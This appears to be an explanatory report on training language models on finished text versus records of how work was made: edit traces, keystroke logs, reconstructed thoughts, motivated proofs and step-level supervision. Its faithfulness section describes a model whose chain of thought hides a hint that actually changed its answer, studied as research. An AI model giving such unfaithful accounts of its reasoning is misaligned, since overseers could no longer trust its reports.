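# Training language models on finished text or on records of how it was made

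## What a process record is and what models are trained on

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers train it to predict an enormous quantity of existing writing, most of which is finished text, meaning the final version of a work, such as a published article, a textbook proof or a released program. A process record is data from a person's work in progress, such as drafts, keystrokes, edits or spoken thoughts. Researchers disagree about whether models lose something by learning mainly from finished text and whether process records would supply what is missing.

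A very small program shows the difference. Suppose a student wants to draw a snowman in Pencil Code, a free website where beginners write short programs that steer a "turtle" around the screen. The finished program has three lines:

```
dot lightblue, 100
fd 80
dot lightblue, 60
```

It draws a disc 100 units wide, moves the turtle 80 units up the screen and draws a smaller disc there. An edit trace is the ordered series of versions that a text or program passed through. For the same snowman it might look like this:

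| Time | Program | Result when run |
|---|---|---|
| 14:12:37 | `dot babyblue, 100` | Error: no such colour |
| 14:12:51 | `dot lightblue, 100` | One disc |
| 14:14:20 | `dot lightblue, 100` then `dot lightblue, 60` | Still one disc, because the small one lies on top of the large one |
| 14:19:02 | A loop that draws both sizes | The same picture |
| 14:21:40 | The three lines above | A snowman |

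Only the trace shows that the student drew the body before thinking about the head, tried a loop and discarded it, and noticed two separate mistakes. It also shows that three lines took nine minutes, about half of them in a single gap.

The bad colour name comes from an example in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces* (Ross, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), which describes models trained on the traces of real Pencil Code users. Each trace holds a time-stamped copy of the program from each run, so whatever the student typed and deleted between two runs is lost. The traces can still be used to measure things that a final program cannot show, such as "goal backtracking", the share of edits that take the program further from its eventual form. In the snowman trace, one edit in four, the loop, does this.

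The edits that produce a piece of prose are also missing from the finished text. For *ScholaWrite*, Le, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded graduate students writing computer science papers over four months. One entry contains a time, the text before an edit ("One important expct of studying a LLMs is"), the text after it ("One important aspect of studying LLMs is") and a label, "fluency", for the writer's apparent intention. Across five papers, the participating writers added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000 that readers of the published papers don't see.

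### How models learn from text

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In next-token prediction the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far, and training adjusts the network so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average over the training texts of

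Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token at position t, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) sets out. Nothing in the formula marks a token as wise or foolish. A model that trains on the finished snowman learns that `fd 80` follows the first disc. A model that trains on the trace learns that people tend to forget it.

Pre-training, by far the largest stage, applies this objective to all kinds of text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and methods behind every stage of an open family of models. Their pre-training mix held 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code on GitHub, with the rest from mathematics pages, papers and encyclopedias. Nearly all of this is writing that somebody chose to make public.

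Data cleaning probably shifts the training data further toward finished text, though nobody designed it to. When several web pages were near-copies, the Olmo team kept the most recently crawled one, so if an author corrected a page, the earlier wording would tend to drop out. For PDFs that contained personal information, the team asked whether that type of document was meant for the public. This is a sensible privacy rule, but it makes private notes and drafts less likely to be kept.

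Continued pre-training keeps the next-token objective but moves to a smaller, selected body of text. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) uses the related term "mid-training" for a stage of this kind that prepares a model for later reinforcement learning, and it stresses high-quality, task-related data over volume. The Olmo team used 100 billion tokens for this stage, less than a fiftieth of the pre-training total. Experiments with process records usually use continued pre-training because it takes less compute. Ross and colleagues, for example, continued the pre-training of small existing models on student traces.

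Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of a prompt and a desired response. The model again predicts tokens, but only those in the response count toward the training loss. Some responses in Olmo's fine-tuning data contain long reasoning before the answer, and these are synthetic, meaning that models wrote them. A current model may therefore be trained on a lot of text that looks like thinking, but little that a person produced while thinking.

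In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes its own outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from a second network that has learned people's preferences between pairs of answers, or from a fixed rule that compares the model's answer with a reference answer, as *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) explains. With a fixed rule, nobody has to show the model how to reach the answer.

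### Kinds of process record

The coarsest records are drafts and saved versions. In *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution*, Lo Sardo, Gravino and colleagues (2023) used the version history of Google Docs to collect essays from writing workshops. Google Docs saved a snapshot about once a minute while the writer was active. A series of such snapshots is an edit trace.

A keystroke log is much more detailed. It lists every key pressed while a text was written, including deletions, with the time of each press, so it also shows pauses. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) analysed 869 logs of researchers editing abstracts, which contained 236,033 edits, or roughly 270 per abstract. That is too much raw data to read, so software sorts it into phases. In the scheme that *IRIS* (2026) adopts, a long pause before a burst of typing counts as planning, fast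 typing counts as turning ideas into words, and a stretch with more than three deletions counts as reviewing. The log contains only keys and times, so the label "planning" is an interpretation of a pause.

A think-aloud protocol is a transcript of what a person said when asked to voice their thoughts while doing a task. Researchers also collect retrospective accounts, in which the writer explains the process afterwards, but these depend on memory. All these records are scarce compared with finished text. Lo Sardo and colleagues judged in 2023 that data on how individual texts develop was rare or absent at the scale that language processing needs. Companies have since become interested in such data. Meta collected activity data from its own employees for AI training before suspending the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan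 backfired* (2026).

Three other kinds of text resemble process records, but none records a person at work. One is the chain of thought, which is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) give the example of evaluating (x² − 1)(x + 1)/(x³ − x) − 1/x at x = π. Strong models of the time failed when they answered at once. When told to think step by step, a model could cancel the common factors, reduce the expression to (x + 1)/x − 1/x, and arrive at 1. Newer reasoning models write much longer chains that include plans, doubts and apparent realisations. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes such text only as resembling the articulation of a thought process.

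Latent thoughts are the unrecorded thinking assumed to lie behind a finished text. The term treats this thinking as a hidden variable, a quantity that nobody observed but that a model can try to estimate. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this idea. The written estimate is a reconstructed process, which is a plausible account of how a finished text was made, written afterwards by a model. Such an account can be far from a recording. For example, *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) used a prompt that told the model to emulate an expert preparing to write the text and suggested phrases such as "Wait, what was that formula again?" The hesitation comes from the prompt, and nobody knows whether the original author hesitated.

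### Imitating people and scoring a model's own steps

Researchers use "process" for two largely unrelated kinds of training. In one, a model learns to imitate records of human work by next-token prediction. In the other, called process supervision, a model gets training feedback on each step of its own reasoning.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, provide the clearest example of process supervision. They had a model write solutions to mathematics problems and asked people to mark each step as positive, negative or neutral. One problem concerns a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The model calls the numerator x, writes x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and correctly derives 5x = 6x − 14. If it had then written x = 7, a labeller should have marked that step negative, since the answer is 14.

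Lightman and colleagues used many such marks to train a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of another model's reasoning. It estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities, so five steps at 0.9 each give about 0.59. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an outcome reward is 1 if the answer passes a check and 0 if it does not, while a process reward is the sum of the step scores, Σₜ rₜ. The step scores show where the model went wrong, but they cost more to collect, and a badly specified step score is easier to exploit.

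| Training method | Who wrote the steps | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a process record | A person, while working | The text of the record |
| Imitating a worked solution | A person, usually after solving the problem | The text of the solution |
| Imitating a reconstructed process | A model, working back from finished text | The text of the reconstruction |
| Process supervision | The model in training, or another model | A score for each step |
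| Outcome supervision | The model in training, or another model | A score for the final answer |

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) use the label "process-based" for two of these rows: imitating human-written solutions to school mathematics problems, and learning from people's marks on steps that a model wrote. Their best-known comparison found final-answer errors of 22.3% for a process-based model and 23.5% for an outcome-based one. That process-based model had imitated human solutions, so the figures are no evidence about marking steps, which the paper tested separately. They are also weak evidence about process records, because a tidy worked solution is closer to finished text than to a record of somebody solving the problem. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Ought, a research organisation that favours process-based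 systems, also groups imitation with feedback when it proposes to train components on "human demonstrations or feedback".

The two methods can treat the same step in opposite ways. Next-token training on the snowman trace makes `babyblue` more likely as a first attempt, because a student typed it, while a process reward model would give the same line a low score. Reproducing the mistake is a success for Ross and colleagues, who wanted to predict what students do. So a finding that step-by-step feedback improves a model's mathematics does not show that keystroke logs would, and the finding would still stand if they did not.

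### Faithfulness and calibration

Studies of process supervision often measure more than whether answers are right. One property they measure is faithfulness, the degree to which written reasoning reflects what determined the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. For example, a manager who has already promised a job to a friend may turn down another applicant and write that the applicant lacks experience. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, even if the applicant really does lack experience, because the promise determined the decision.

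Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe the equivalent in a model. Somebody adds a misleading hint to a question, the model changes its answer to match, and its chain of thought stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. They require three things of a faithful chain of thought C, given a prompt P and an answer A:

- It is sufficient: someone who reads C can tell what the answer will be, so the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
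- It is complete: once C is known, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- It is necessary: changing C changes the answer.

The manager's letter passes the first test and fails the other two.

Nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly, so researchers rely on proxies for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that conclusions can therefore vary between tasks and models. Jia and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. One reported the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and the other in 54.3%, yet one of the team's measures of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order.

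Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. The usual measure for models is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines both this measure and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that assigns 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 70 right has a calibration error of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.25. If it assigned 70% to every answer, the calibration error would fall to zero but the Brier score only to 0.21, and its confidence still wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

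Finished text may be poor training data for calibration. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model trained on it learns how people express confidence but not how often they are right. Calibration is also independent of faithfulness, since a forecaster can give well-calibrated probabilities and still invent her reasons for them.

### Four views and where they part

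Xiang and colleagues hold that finished text leaves out how people solve hard problems, and that a model needs training on the missing exploration, which they call Meta Chain-of-Thought. Ruan and colleagues agree that finished text is the compressed result of a longer thought process, but think a model can infer much of what is missing. A rival position is that rewarding correct results makes human process records unnecessary, because a model can find workable methods by trial and error. Ought holds that people should supervise reasoning they can follow, especially on long-range questions where the outcome arrives too late to learn from.

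The dispute over human records is about whether enough of them exist, whether they show real thinking, and whether training on them teaches a model anything it could not get from inference or trial and error. Xiang and colleagues' diagnosis does not settle this even if it is correct, because they propose to produce the missing exploration largely with search algorithms and synthetic data. Ought's case depends instead on whether feedback on visible steps yields reasoning that people can trust. A model could become much better at mathematics without providing any more evidence about that.

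## The view that finished text leaves out how problems are solved

The case for this view comes mostly from mathematics, where doing the work and writing it up are very different activities. Some theorems take weeks to prove, and only the last day's work gets into the paper, according to *Learning the Mathematical Process* (2025), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. A model trained on the paper gets no record of the earlier weeks. People who hold this view accept that such a model learns a good deal of mathematics, but they object that it learns what solutions look like, which is a poor guide to finding them when problems are hard.

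### Easy problems and hard problems

Xiang and colleagues grant that a model can often learn to solve problems from finished text alone. To solve 5x = 6x − 14, a pupil subtracts 5x from both sides, adds 14 and gets x = 14. A textbook gives those steps in that order, so a model that learns to continue the text has learned a way to solve the problem. They think this holds for most school algebra, counting and basic geometry.

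For hard problems they propose a different account of where the text came from:

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

Here q is the question, s₁ to sₙ are the n steps of the written solution, and a is the answer. The symbols z₁ to z_K stand for K thoughts the solver had along the way but left out of the write-up, such as guesses, small experiments and abandoned approaches. Each arrow means "and then, given everything so far". The thoughts came one after another, but the brackets mean that the written steps are produced together. The solver composed the solution once she knew how it would end, so its first step may be there only because of its last. The sequence from q to z_K is the Meta Chain-of-Thought, the reasoning that led to the written chain of thought.

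They also write the idea as a probability:

P(s₁, …, sₙ, a | q) ∝ ∫ P(s₁, …, sₙ, a | z₁, …, z_K, q) · Πₜ P(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁, q) dZ

A model that trains on questions and written solutions has to learn the left-hand side of the equation directly. The right-hand side shows how much work that may involve. It multiplies the probability of each train of thought Z that could have led to the solution by the probability that Z would produce this write-up, then adds up the results. A network does a limited amount of computation before each token, so if the hidden thinking is long enough, the network cannot fit it in before writing the first step. The usual argument for chains of thought is that an answer may take too much work to compute in one go. Xiang and colleagues apply the same argument to the steps themselves.

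### The windmill problem

Their example comes from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The problem starts with a finite set of at least two points in the plane, no three on one line. A line through one of the points, P, turns clockwise about P, its pivot, until it meets another point, Q. It then turns clockwise about Q until it meets another point, and so on for ever. The task is to determine whether the starting point and line can be chosen so that this "windmill" uses every point as a pivot infinitely often.

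The choice of starting line matters. Suppose three points form a triangle and a fourth lies inside it. A line that starts by touching the triangle only at one corner will pivot around the three corners forever and never reach the point inside.

The answer is nevertheless yes. For a set of 101 points, the proof goes like this:

1. Start with a line through one point that leaves 50 points on each side.
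2. Whenever the pivot changes from P to Q, P ends up on the side that Q has just left. So the line goes on having 50 points on each side, except at the instants when it touches two points at once.
3. Pick any other point T. Some line through T also has 50 points on each side, and within half a turn the windmill's line becomes parallel to it. Two different parallel lines cannot both split the points 50–50, so they must be the same line, and T is the pivot.
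4. The line never stops turning, so this happens again every half-turn.

Any odd number of points works in the same way, and an even number needs only a small change.

Xiang and colleagues argue that one must already know the whole approach to start writing this solution. The question doesn't mention the two sides of the line or suggest counting what lies on them. Step 1 is useful only because of step 2, and step 2 matters only because of the idea in step 3. A human reader can take step 1 on trust and wait for the explanation, but a model in training has to give it a high probability straight after the question, before any reason for it has appeared.

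In an invented example of the missing thoughts, the solver might first try the outline of the set and notice that the line can get stuck on it. They might then draw five points, turn a ruler through them, and notice that the number of points on the left never changes. Only after asking which number would force the line through the middle of the set would they reach step 1.

According to Xiang and colleagues, most contestants tried the convex hull (the outline a rubber band would make around the points) or methods from graph theory and made no progress, while those who succeeded drew and experimented. The paper cites no evidence for this. It is easier to believe its other observation, that the solution is all over the internet but explanations of why the convex hull fails are rare. The proof printed in the paper supports their point, because it never states step 2, the fact that everything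 else depends on.

If hard solutions come from a long search, a model should do better when it can search too. Xiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on written solutions and tested it on 500 competition problems. During training, the share it solved on the first attempt rose from about 20% to 40%. When the fully trained model had 64 attempts at each problem, it solved close to 85% of them at least once. So the model could often produce a correct solution to a problem it had failed on the first attempt. This measure assumes a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt, and the team conceded that the gap between one attempt and 64 might close in larger models.

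They also looked at o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It wrote about as much as a human solution on the easiest problems and far more on harder ones, while older models stayed near the human length on all of them. This fits the formula, in which an easy problem involves little hidden thinking, but it doesn't show whether the extra text resembles what a person would think.

In January 2025, Xiang and colleagues pointed out that GPT-4o and Claude struggled with the harder levels of a school competition benchmark, but that evidence is now out of date. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, with the assistance of Claude. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code for a proof checker, as Yates reports in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*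 (2026). Without model failures to support it, the view now rests on the claim that models would learn faster, or judge better which ideas to pursue, if their training text included the thinking behind it.

### Motivated proofs

Long before language models existed, mathematicians complained that finished proofs leave out the thinking behind them. In a 1949 article, George Pólya described how a correct proof can still leave its reader dissatisfied. He thought readers want to see both that each step is right and how it advances the argument. Morris, in *Motivated Proofs*, adds that they want to see where the step came from.

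*Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024) proposes motivated proofs as a standard for the data used to train and test models. An unmotivated proof produces an object and checks that it works, while a motivated proof explains how to arrive at the object. In one example, some power of a quantity x equals zero, say xʳ = 0. Among ordinary numbers only zero has this property, but in arithmetic modulo 8, where 8 counts as 0, the number 2 does too, since 2³ = 8. The task is to prove that 1 + x has an inverse, meaning something that multiplies with it to give 1.

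**Unmotivated proof.** Let y = 1 − x + x² − … ± xʳ⁻¹. Multiplying out gives (1 + x)y = 1 ± xʳ = 1.

**Motivated proof.** We look for an inverse of 1 + x without guessing what it is. We have only 1 and x to work with, so we take the most general expression they can form, a₀ + a₁x + … + aₘxᵐ, and leave the whole-number coefficients open. We then multiply it by 1 + x. For the product to equal 1, a₀ must be 1 and the terms in x, x² and so on must cancel, so each coefficient is the negative of the one before: 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on. But nothing cancels the final term, aₘxᵐ⁺¹, so aₘ would have to be 0, and it is 1 or −1. This attempt fails, but it hasn't used the fact that xʳ = 0. If we stop the expression at m = r − 1, the final term is a multiple of xʳ, so it vanishes.

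Anyone can check the short proof. With x = 2, it gives y = 1 − 2 + 4 = 3, and 3 × 3 = 9, which equals 1 modulo 8. But it doesn't show how to find y, and a student who has memorized it may be no better at the next problem. The longer proof includes a failed attempt that shows why the assumption about xʳ is needed. Frieder and colleagues conjecture that a model able to write such proofs would cope better with unfamiliar problems, partly because it couldn't just recite the literature, in which most proofs leave out how they were found.

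Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and a co-author of that paper, has made the fullest case for changing the data. He calls an unexplained object a rabbit out of a hat. In *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (2022), he gives as a clear example a step that fills in an unknown with a term found nowhere in the problem so far. In *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (September 2025), he argued that having the wrong kind of data was a bigger problem for AI in mathematics than having too little. When he asked a model for a proof beyond its ability, it would often imitate a research paper, produce a rabbit and then wrongly argue that it worked. A rabbit that fails looks much like one that works, so a model that learns from surface appearance can't easily tell them apart.

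He thought published proofs encourage a method he called guess and check. They make it look as if mathematicians simply think of the right object, because they omit the failed guesses and the close study of why each failed. His forecast, now out of date, was that this method would reach a plateau, with models good at questions that a suitable expert would find fairly straightforward but poor at research.

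Gowers planned to collect about 1,000 motivated proofs in two years through a website on which contributors cannot type. They can only select expressions already on the screen, click buttons and accept obvious suggestions, so they must build every object from what is there. He decided against asking mathematicians for stream-of-consciousness accounts because, he wrote, people forget within seconds where an idea came from, and such accounts could focus on the person at the expense of the reasons that made the proof possible to find.

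One of the strongest critics of finished proofs wants motivated proofs in their place, not process records. A motivated proof gives a cleaned-up route to the result, and someone who already knows the result can write it afterwards, so in this report's terms it is a more informative kind of finished text. Computational Complexity also doubts that recordings would be enough, even if cameras captured all of every mathematician's conversations and failed ideas, because most breakthroughs happen inside people's heads and those people can rarely explain them.

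### What learning theory proves

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) also examines, mathematically, whether visible steps make learning easier. It considers a rule that takes a string of tokens and returns the next token. Applying the rule T times, and adding each new token to the string, produces a chain of T tokens. The last token is the answer, and the others are the chain of thought. One learner sees example prompts with only their answers, while another sees the whole chain. Both are then judged only on their final answers to new prompts.

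The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible the set of candidate rules is. The standard measure is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs. Joshi and colleagues prove that a learner who sees only answers needs at most roughly T × d examples, and that for some sets of rules it needs about that many. With d = 10 and T = 1,000, for some sets of rules, any learner with fewer than 5,000 examples will probably still get at least a quarter of new prompts wrong. If the learner sees the steps, the requirement grows only with d × log T. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, improved on this by proving that with visible steps the number of examples needn't grow with T at all. They also found that with hidden steps the number can grow at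 almost any rate from zero to proportional to T, depending on the rules.

A visible chain of 1,000 tokens gives a learner 1,000 examples of the same rule, each showing a string and the token that follows it. A learner that sees only the answer has to consider every chain that could have led to it, and with two possible tokens, the number of candidate chains can double at each step.

The difference in computing time may matter more. Joshi and colleagues consider rules that compare a weighted sum of the last d tokens with a threshold. A learner who sees the steps can find a suitable rule quickly with linear programming, a routine method. Without the steps, no efficient method exists under a standard assumption that certain circuits are hard to learn. That assumption would hold if RSA encryption is secure.

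| | Only answers visible | All steps visible |
|---|---|---|
| Examples needed, with N candidate rules | About log N | About log N |
| Examples needed, with VC dimension d | Up to about T × d | No growth with T |
| Computing time for threshold rules | No efficient method, under the hardness assumption | Efficient |

As the first row of the table shows, hiding the steps does not always increase the number of examples a learner needs. When the set of candidate rules is finite, the same guarantee applies whether or not the learner sees the steps. In practice, the number of examples needed can still differ widely. *CoT Information* (2025) simulated learners that pick at random among all the rules consistent with their data, and seeing the steps cut the number of examples they needed by a factor of about 100 to 1,000.

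Hanneke and colleagues open their paper by imagining a student who watches a master at work and sees the false starts and abandoned approaches as well as the polished proofs. Their theorems cover a much simpler case, in which one fixed rule produces every token, the rule is among the learner's candidates, every chain has the same length, and each token depends only on tokens the learner can see. A record of a person's writing process falls far short of the last assumption. For example, a keystroke log can show that a writer paused for four minutes, but it omits the thoughts during that pause that influenced the next sentence.

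The theorems also differ from practice because they compare seeing none of the intermediate steps with seeing all of them. A published proof already shows many of the steps, and a notebook doesn't record all of them. The theorems do show that intermediate steps can be very valuable, but how much more a notebook would add to a published proof is an empirical question.

### What models can learn from finished text anyway

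The web pages that models train on include some records of people solving problems, such as forums where people post failed attempts and others correct them. In the Polymath projects, professional mathematicians worked on open problems in public blog comments, and CrowdMath did something similar with students. Frieder and colleagues acknowledge that pre-training data covers question-and-answer sites, blogs and teaching material. They call this material a weak signal because nobody can easily judge or control its quality, but they do not measure how weak it is. Computational Complexity finds plenty of text and video online about how to solve competition problems, so an Olympiad question is an odd main example for Xiang and colleagues. Their diagnosis fits research papers better, because those papers seldom mention false steps.

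A model may also work out some of what an author left unsaid. A reader who finishes the windmill proof can go back and see why it starts with 50 points on each side. Xiang and colleagues accept that a network can learn to carry out part of the hidden process in its internal computation, and that larger networks can learn more of it. Ruan and colleagues base their training method on the related idea that a model can write down the missing thoughts.

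In a small test with models that are now old, Frieder and colleagues gave o1-preview a definition of a motivated proof and some examples, then asked it whether particular proofs were motivated. It was right in 52 of 54 trials. Llama 3.2 did much worse. In 12 of 15 trials it accepted unmotivated proofs that it had written itself, perhaps because their length and chatty style made them look motivated. Writing motivated proofs was harder for both models. They often gave a justification before the surprising step, but it did not explain the step. So o1-preview could recognise a motivated proof more reliably than it could write one, roughly as one would expect of a student who had mostly read proofs rather than discovered them.

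Finished proofs are least informative about wrong approaches. A reader can't tell from the windmill solution that the convex hull is tempting, or how long to spend on it before giving up. Gowers still defended this part of the argument in August 2026, after OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) wrote that models did not yet have the "nose" that lets a good mathematician sense early that an idea won't work. ChatGPT would tell him that it had reduced an open problem to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without obvious progress. He didn't see how models would easily acquire this judgement from tidied-up proofs.

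He also noticed that nearly all of the most famous AI results until then were examples or counterexamples, which suit a solver that can try many things quickly. The Riemann hypothesis, proved three months later, doesn't fit that pattern, because its proof had to cover infinitely many cases. This weakens the evidence for a lasting handicap, though it doesn't show that human process records are useless. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish what their models train on, so outsiders can't tell how many of these records the models had seen.

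Gowers himself gave a good reason to doubt that records are essential. Human mathematicians rarely see one another's false starts either, and they learn to do research largely by doing it. He suggested that a model might acquire some of their judgement if its training rewarded solutions and penalised exploring too many dead ends.

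## The view that a model can infer the missing process from finished text

People also learn mostly from finished text, and they need far less of it than language models do. Ruan and colleagues think this is partly because of how people read. A careful reader of a research paper compares its claims with what they already know and tries to recover the reasoning the author left out. If a model could do the same, it could supply much of the missing process itself, and nobody would have to record authors at work.

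### Latent thoughts

Ruan and colleagues give the example of a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton that "GPT-4 is humanity's butterfly". The remark is obscure on its own because it leaves out two thoughts, that GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human writing and that this resembles the way a caterpillar turns what it has eaten into a butterfly. A model that trains on the remark has to learn to predict "butterfly" when neither thought is in the text.

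The method treats the thoughts, Z, as coming first and the text, X, as following from them:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z)

Here p(Z) is the probability that someone would have the thoughts Z, and p(X | Z) is the probability that someone who had them would write the text X. Ordinary pre-training estimates only p(X), the probability of the text. Since nobody recorded Z, the method also needs q(Z | X), a learned guess at the thoughts behind a given text.

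Ruan and colleagues use next-token prediction to train one network on thoughts and text in both orders. They cut each document into chunks of about eight sentences, pair each chunk (X) with a written thought (Z), and flip a coin to decide which comes first. If the thought comes first, the model learns to think and then write, p(Z, X). If the chunk comes first, the model learns to infer the thought from the text, q(Z | X).

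The first thoughts came from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The team showed it each chunk with the text before it and asked for the missing background knowledge and reasoning. One web page described a statistical method that starts by subtracting the average from the data, but gave little reason for this step beyond calling it necessary. GPT-4o-mini added that without it the variances would be skewed and the results misleading. A good textbook would include this kind of explanation, but it has none of the hesitation or wrong turns of a person working something out.

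In the main experiment, the team continued pre-training TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The training budget was 8 billion tokens, but the team limited the mathematical web text to 480 million distinct tokens, so the rest had to be repeated or synthetic text. They then tested the model on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

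| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion tokens of similar text, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Step-by-step paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The 480 million tokens with latent thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Adding the thoughts helped more than having 17 times as much real text. Comparing them with the paraphrases is more informative, because GPT-4o-mini wrote those too and could add its own knowledge. The paraphrases account for about two-thirds of the improvement on MATH and just over half of it on GSM8K. The rest seems to depend on keeping the original text and attaching thoughts to it.

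### A model that improves its own thoughts

A model that learns from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts is limited by their quality. Ruan and colleagues therefore built a loop in which the model writes thoughts, trains on them and then writes better ones:

1. Train a starting model on 240 million tokens of text with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini.
2. For each chunk of a separate, larger body of text, have the current model write four candidate thoughts.
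3. Choose one at random, with chances proportional to the weight w = p(Z) · p(X | Z) / q(Z | X).
4. Train a new model on the text and the chosen thoughts, then return to step 2 with that model.

This is a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing a hidden variable and refitting the model. The weight allows the guesses to improve. Suppose the chunk is the first step of the windmill proof, which starts with a line that leaves 50 points on each side. The numbers below are invented, and real ones would be far smaller.

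| Candidate thought | p(Z) | p(X \| Z) | q(Z \| X) | Weight | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We need a starting line." | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 13% |
| "The number on each side never changes, so start in the middle." | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.120 | 81% |
| "Start with 50 points on each side." | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.009 | 6% |

The vague thought is easy to have but doesn't lead to the text. The third thought predicts the text very well because it copies it, but a writer is unlikely to think of it beforehand, and it is easy to write afterwards. The useful thought is best because it is reasonably natural and makes the next step likely.

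MATH scores rose over three rounds of the loop, and also in a fourth when the team fine-tuned each model on similar problems before testing it. Drawing more candidates also helped, at least up to eight per chunk. But on GSM8K, scores without fine-tuning fell from round to round, while staying above those of models trained on raw text. Ruan and colleagues suspected that training on so much mathematical text had made the model worse at handling everyday language.

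### Thinking Augmented Pre-training

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training*, used a simpler method at a much larger scale. They gave an existing model a document, asked it to simulate the thoughts of an expert analysing it, and added the result to the end. They then trained on both with ordinary next-token prediction.

They argue that some tokens are correct and valuable but too hard to learn directly. For example, 890 is the largest whole number n for which n + 10 divides n³ + 100. A model can memorise "890", but it needs the steps to learn something general. Dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900, and n can be at most 890.

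The team trained two 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens. They trained one on documents alone and the other on documents with thoughts, so the second model's training covered about a third as many documents.

| Test | Documents only | Documents with thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.2% | 50.1% |
| MATH | 9.1% | 21.8% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 26.2% | 46.7% |

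The model trained with thoughts needed about a third as many tokens as the model without them to reach a given level of performance. Another experiment limited the documents to 10 billion tokens and the training budget to 40 billion. The model without thoughts trained on the documents four times and stopped improving, while the model with thoughts continued to improve.

Wang and colleagues also reported large gains from continuing the training of existing models. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 18.6% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, after training on an extra 100 billion tokens and a final fine-tuning. The model it was compared with scored 5.8% but had only the fine-tuning, so this result doesn't separate the effect of the thoughts from the effect of more training.

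Each thought comes after its document, so it cannot help the model predict that document and is more like a reader's notes than an author's plan. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a variant that inserts thoughts between passages, where they can help predict what follows, without changing the original wording.

To get closer to the thinking that comes before a text, Wang and colleagues trained a model to work back from a question and its answer to the thoughts in between, then used it to write thoughts for the documents. Scores on a set of engineering entrance problems rose from 36.0% to 41.7%, but scores on a programming test fell from 64.6% to 57.3%. So the large gains don't seem to require thoughts that imitate an author's.

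### Rebuilding software projects

Both methods add fairly local thoughts to a text. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead tried to reconstruct the whole development of about 300,000 code repositories, the collections of files that make up software projects. They argued that a finished repository doesn't show the planning, debugging and refinement that produced it.

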